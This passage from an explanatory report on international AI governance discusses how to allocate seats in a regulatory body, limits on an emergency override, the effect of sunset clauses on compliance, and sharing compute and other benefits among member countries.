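Allocating seats is harder because the two main groups want opposite things. Basing votes on computing power would reassure the United States and China, but other countries would see a body controlled by the countries it regulates. Equal regional seats would answer Bridgetown's complaint, but the United States and China might ignore decisions they could not influence. The fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, offers a compromise. Its committee has seven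 members from developed countries and seven from developing ones, and a contested decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. Any four members of either group can therefore block a decision. This arrangement is fair, but it would be too slow for deciding whether to halt a model.

Many governments would refuse to join an agreement without an emergency override, which would let them suspend a rule in a crisis such as a cyberattack. But a state could also treat a rival's progress as an emergency. The agreement could limit abuse by requiring immediate notice, ending each suspension after 30 days and letting the other members suspend the same rule, but a state might still gain a month's lead.

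A sunset clause, which ends an agreement on a set date unless members renew it, reassures governments that they are not giving up power for good, but it also weakens their reason to comply. In the earlier example of two countries that promise to hold back their developers, the agreement could survive when the gain from cheating was small and cheating was discovered within six months. If the agreement also has a 10 percent chance of lapsing each month, cheating must be discovered within three months. A fixed final date is worse, because nobody can punish cheating in the last month, and each side will expect the other to start cheating earlier. It would be safer to hold regular reviews and let the agreement continue unless members voted to end it.

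Sharing benefits such as computing time, money and help with testing answers the fear that safety rules are meant to keep other countries behind. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Finland's government considered a fairer distribution of AI's benefits part of the summit's main message. Shared benefits would also give members something to lose by leaving. However, a body that wanted to keep its members might hesitate to cut off a country that broke the rules, and rich countries might worry that shared chips would help train dangerous models. The body could have one office distribute the benefits and another judge compliance. It could also offer computing time on supervised machines instead of handing over chips, though some recipients would then complain that they still could not use AI on their own terms.
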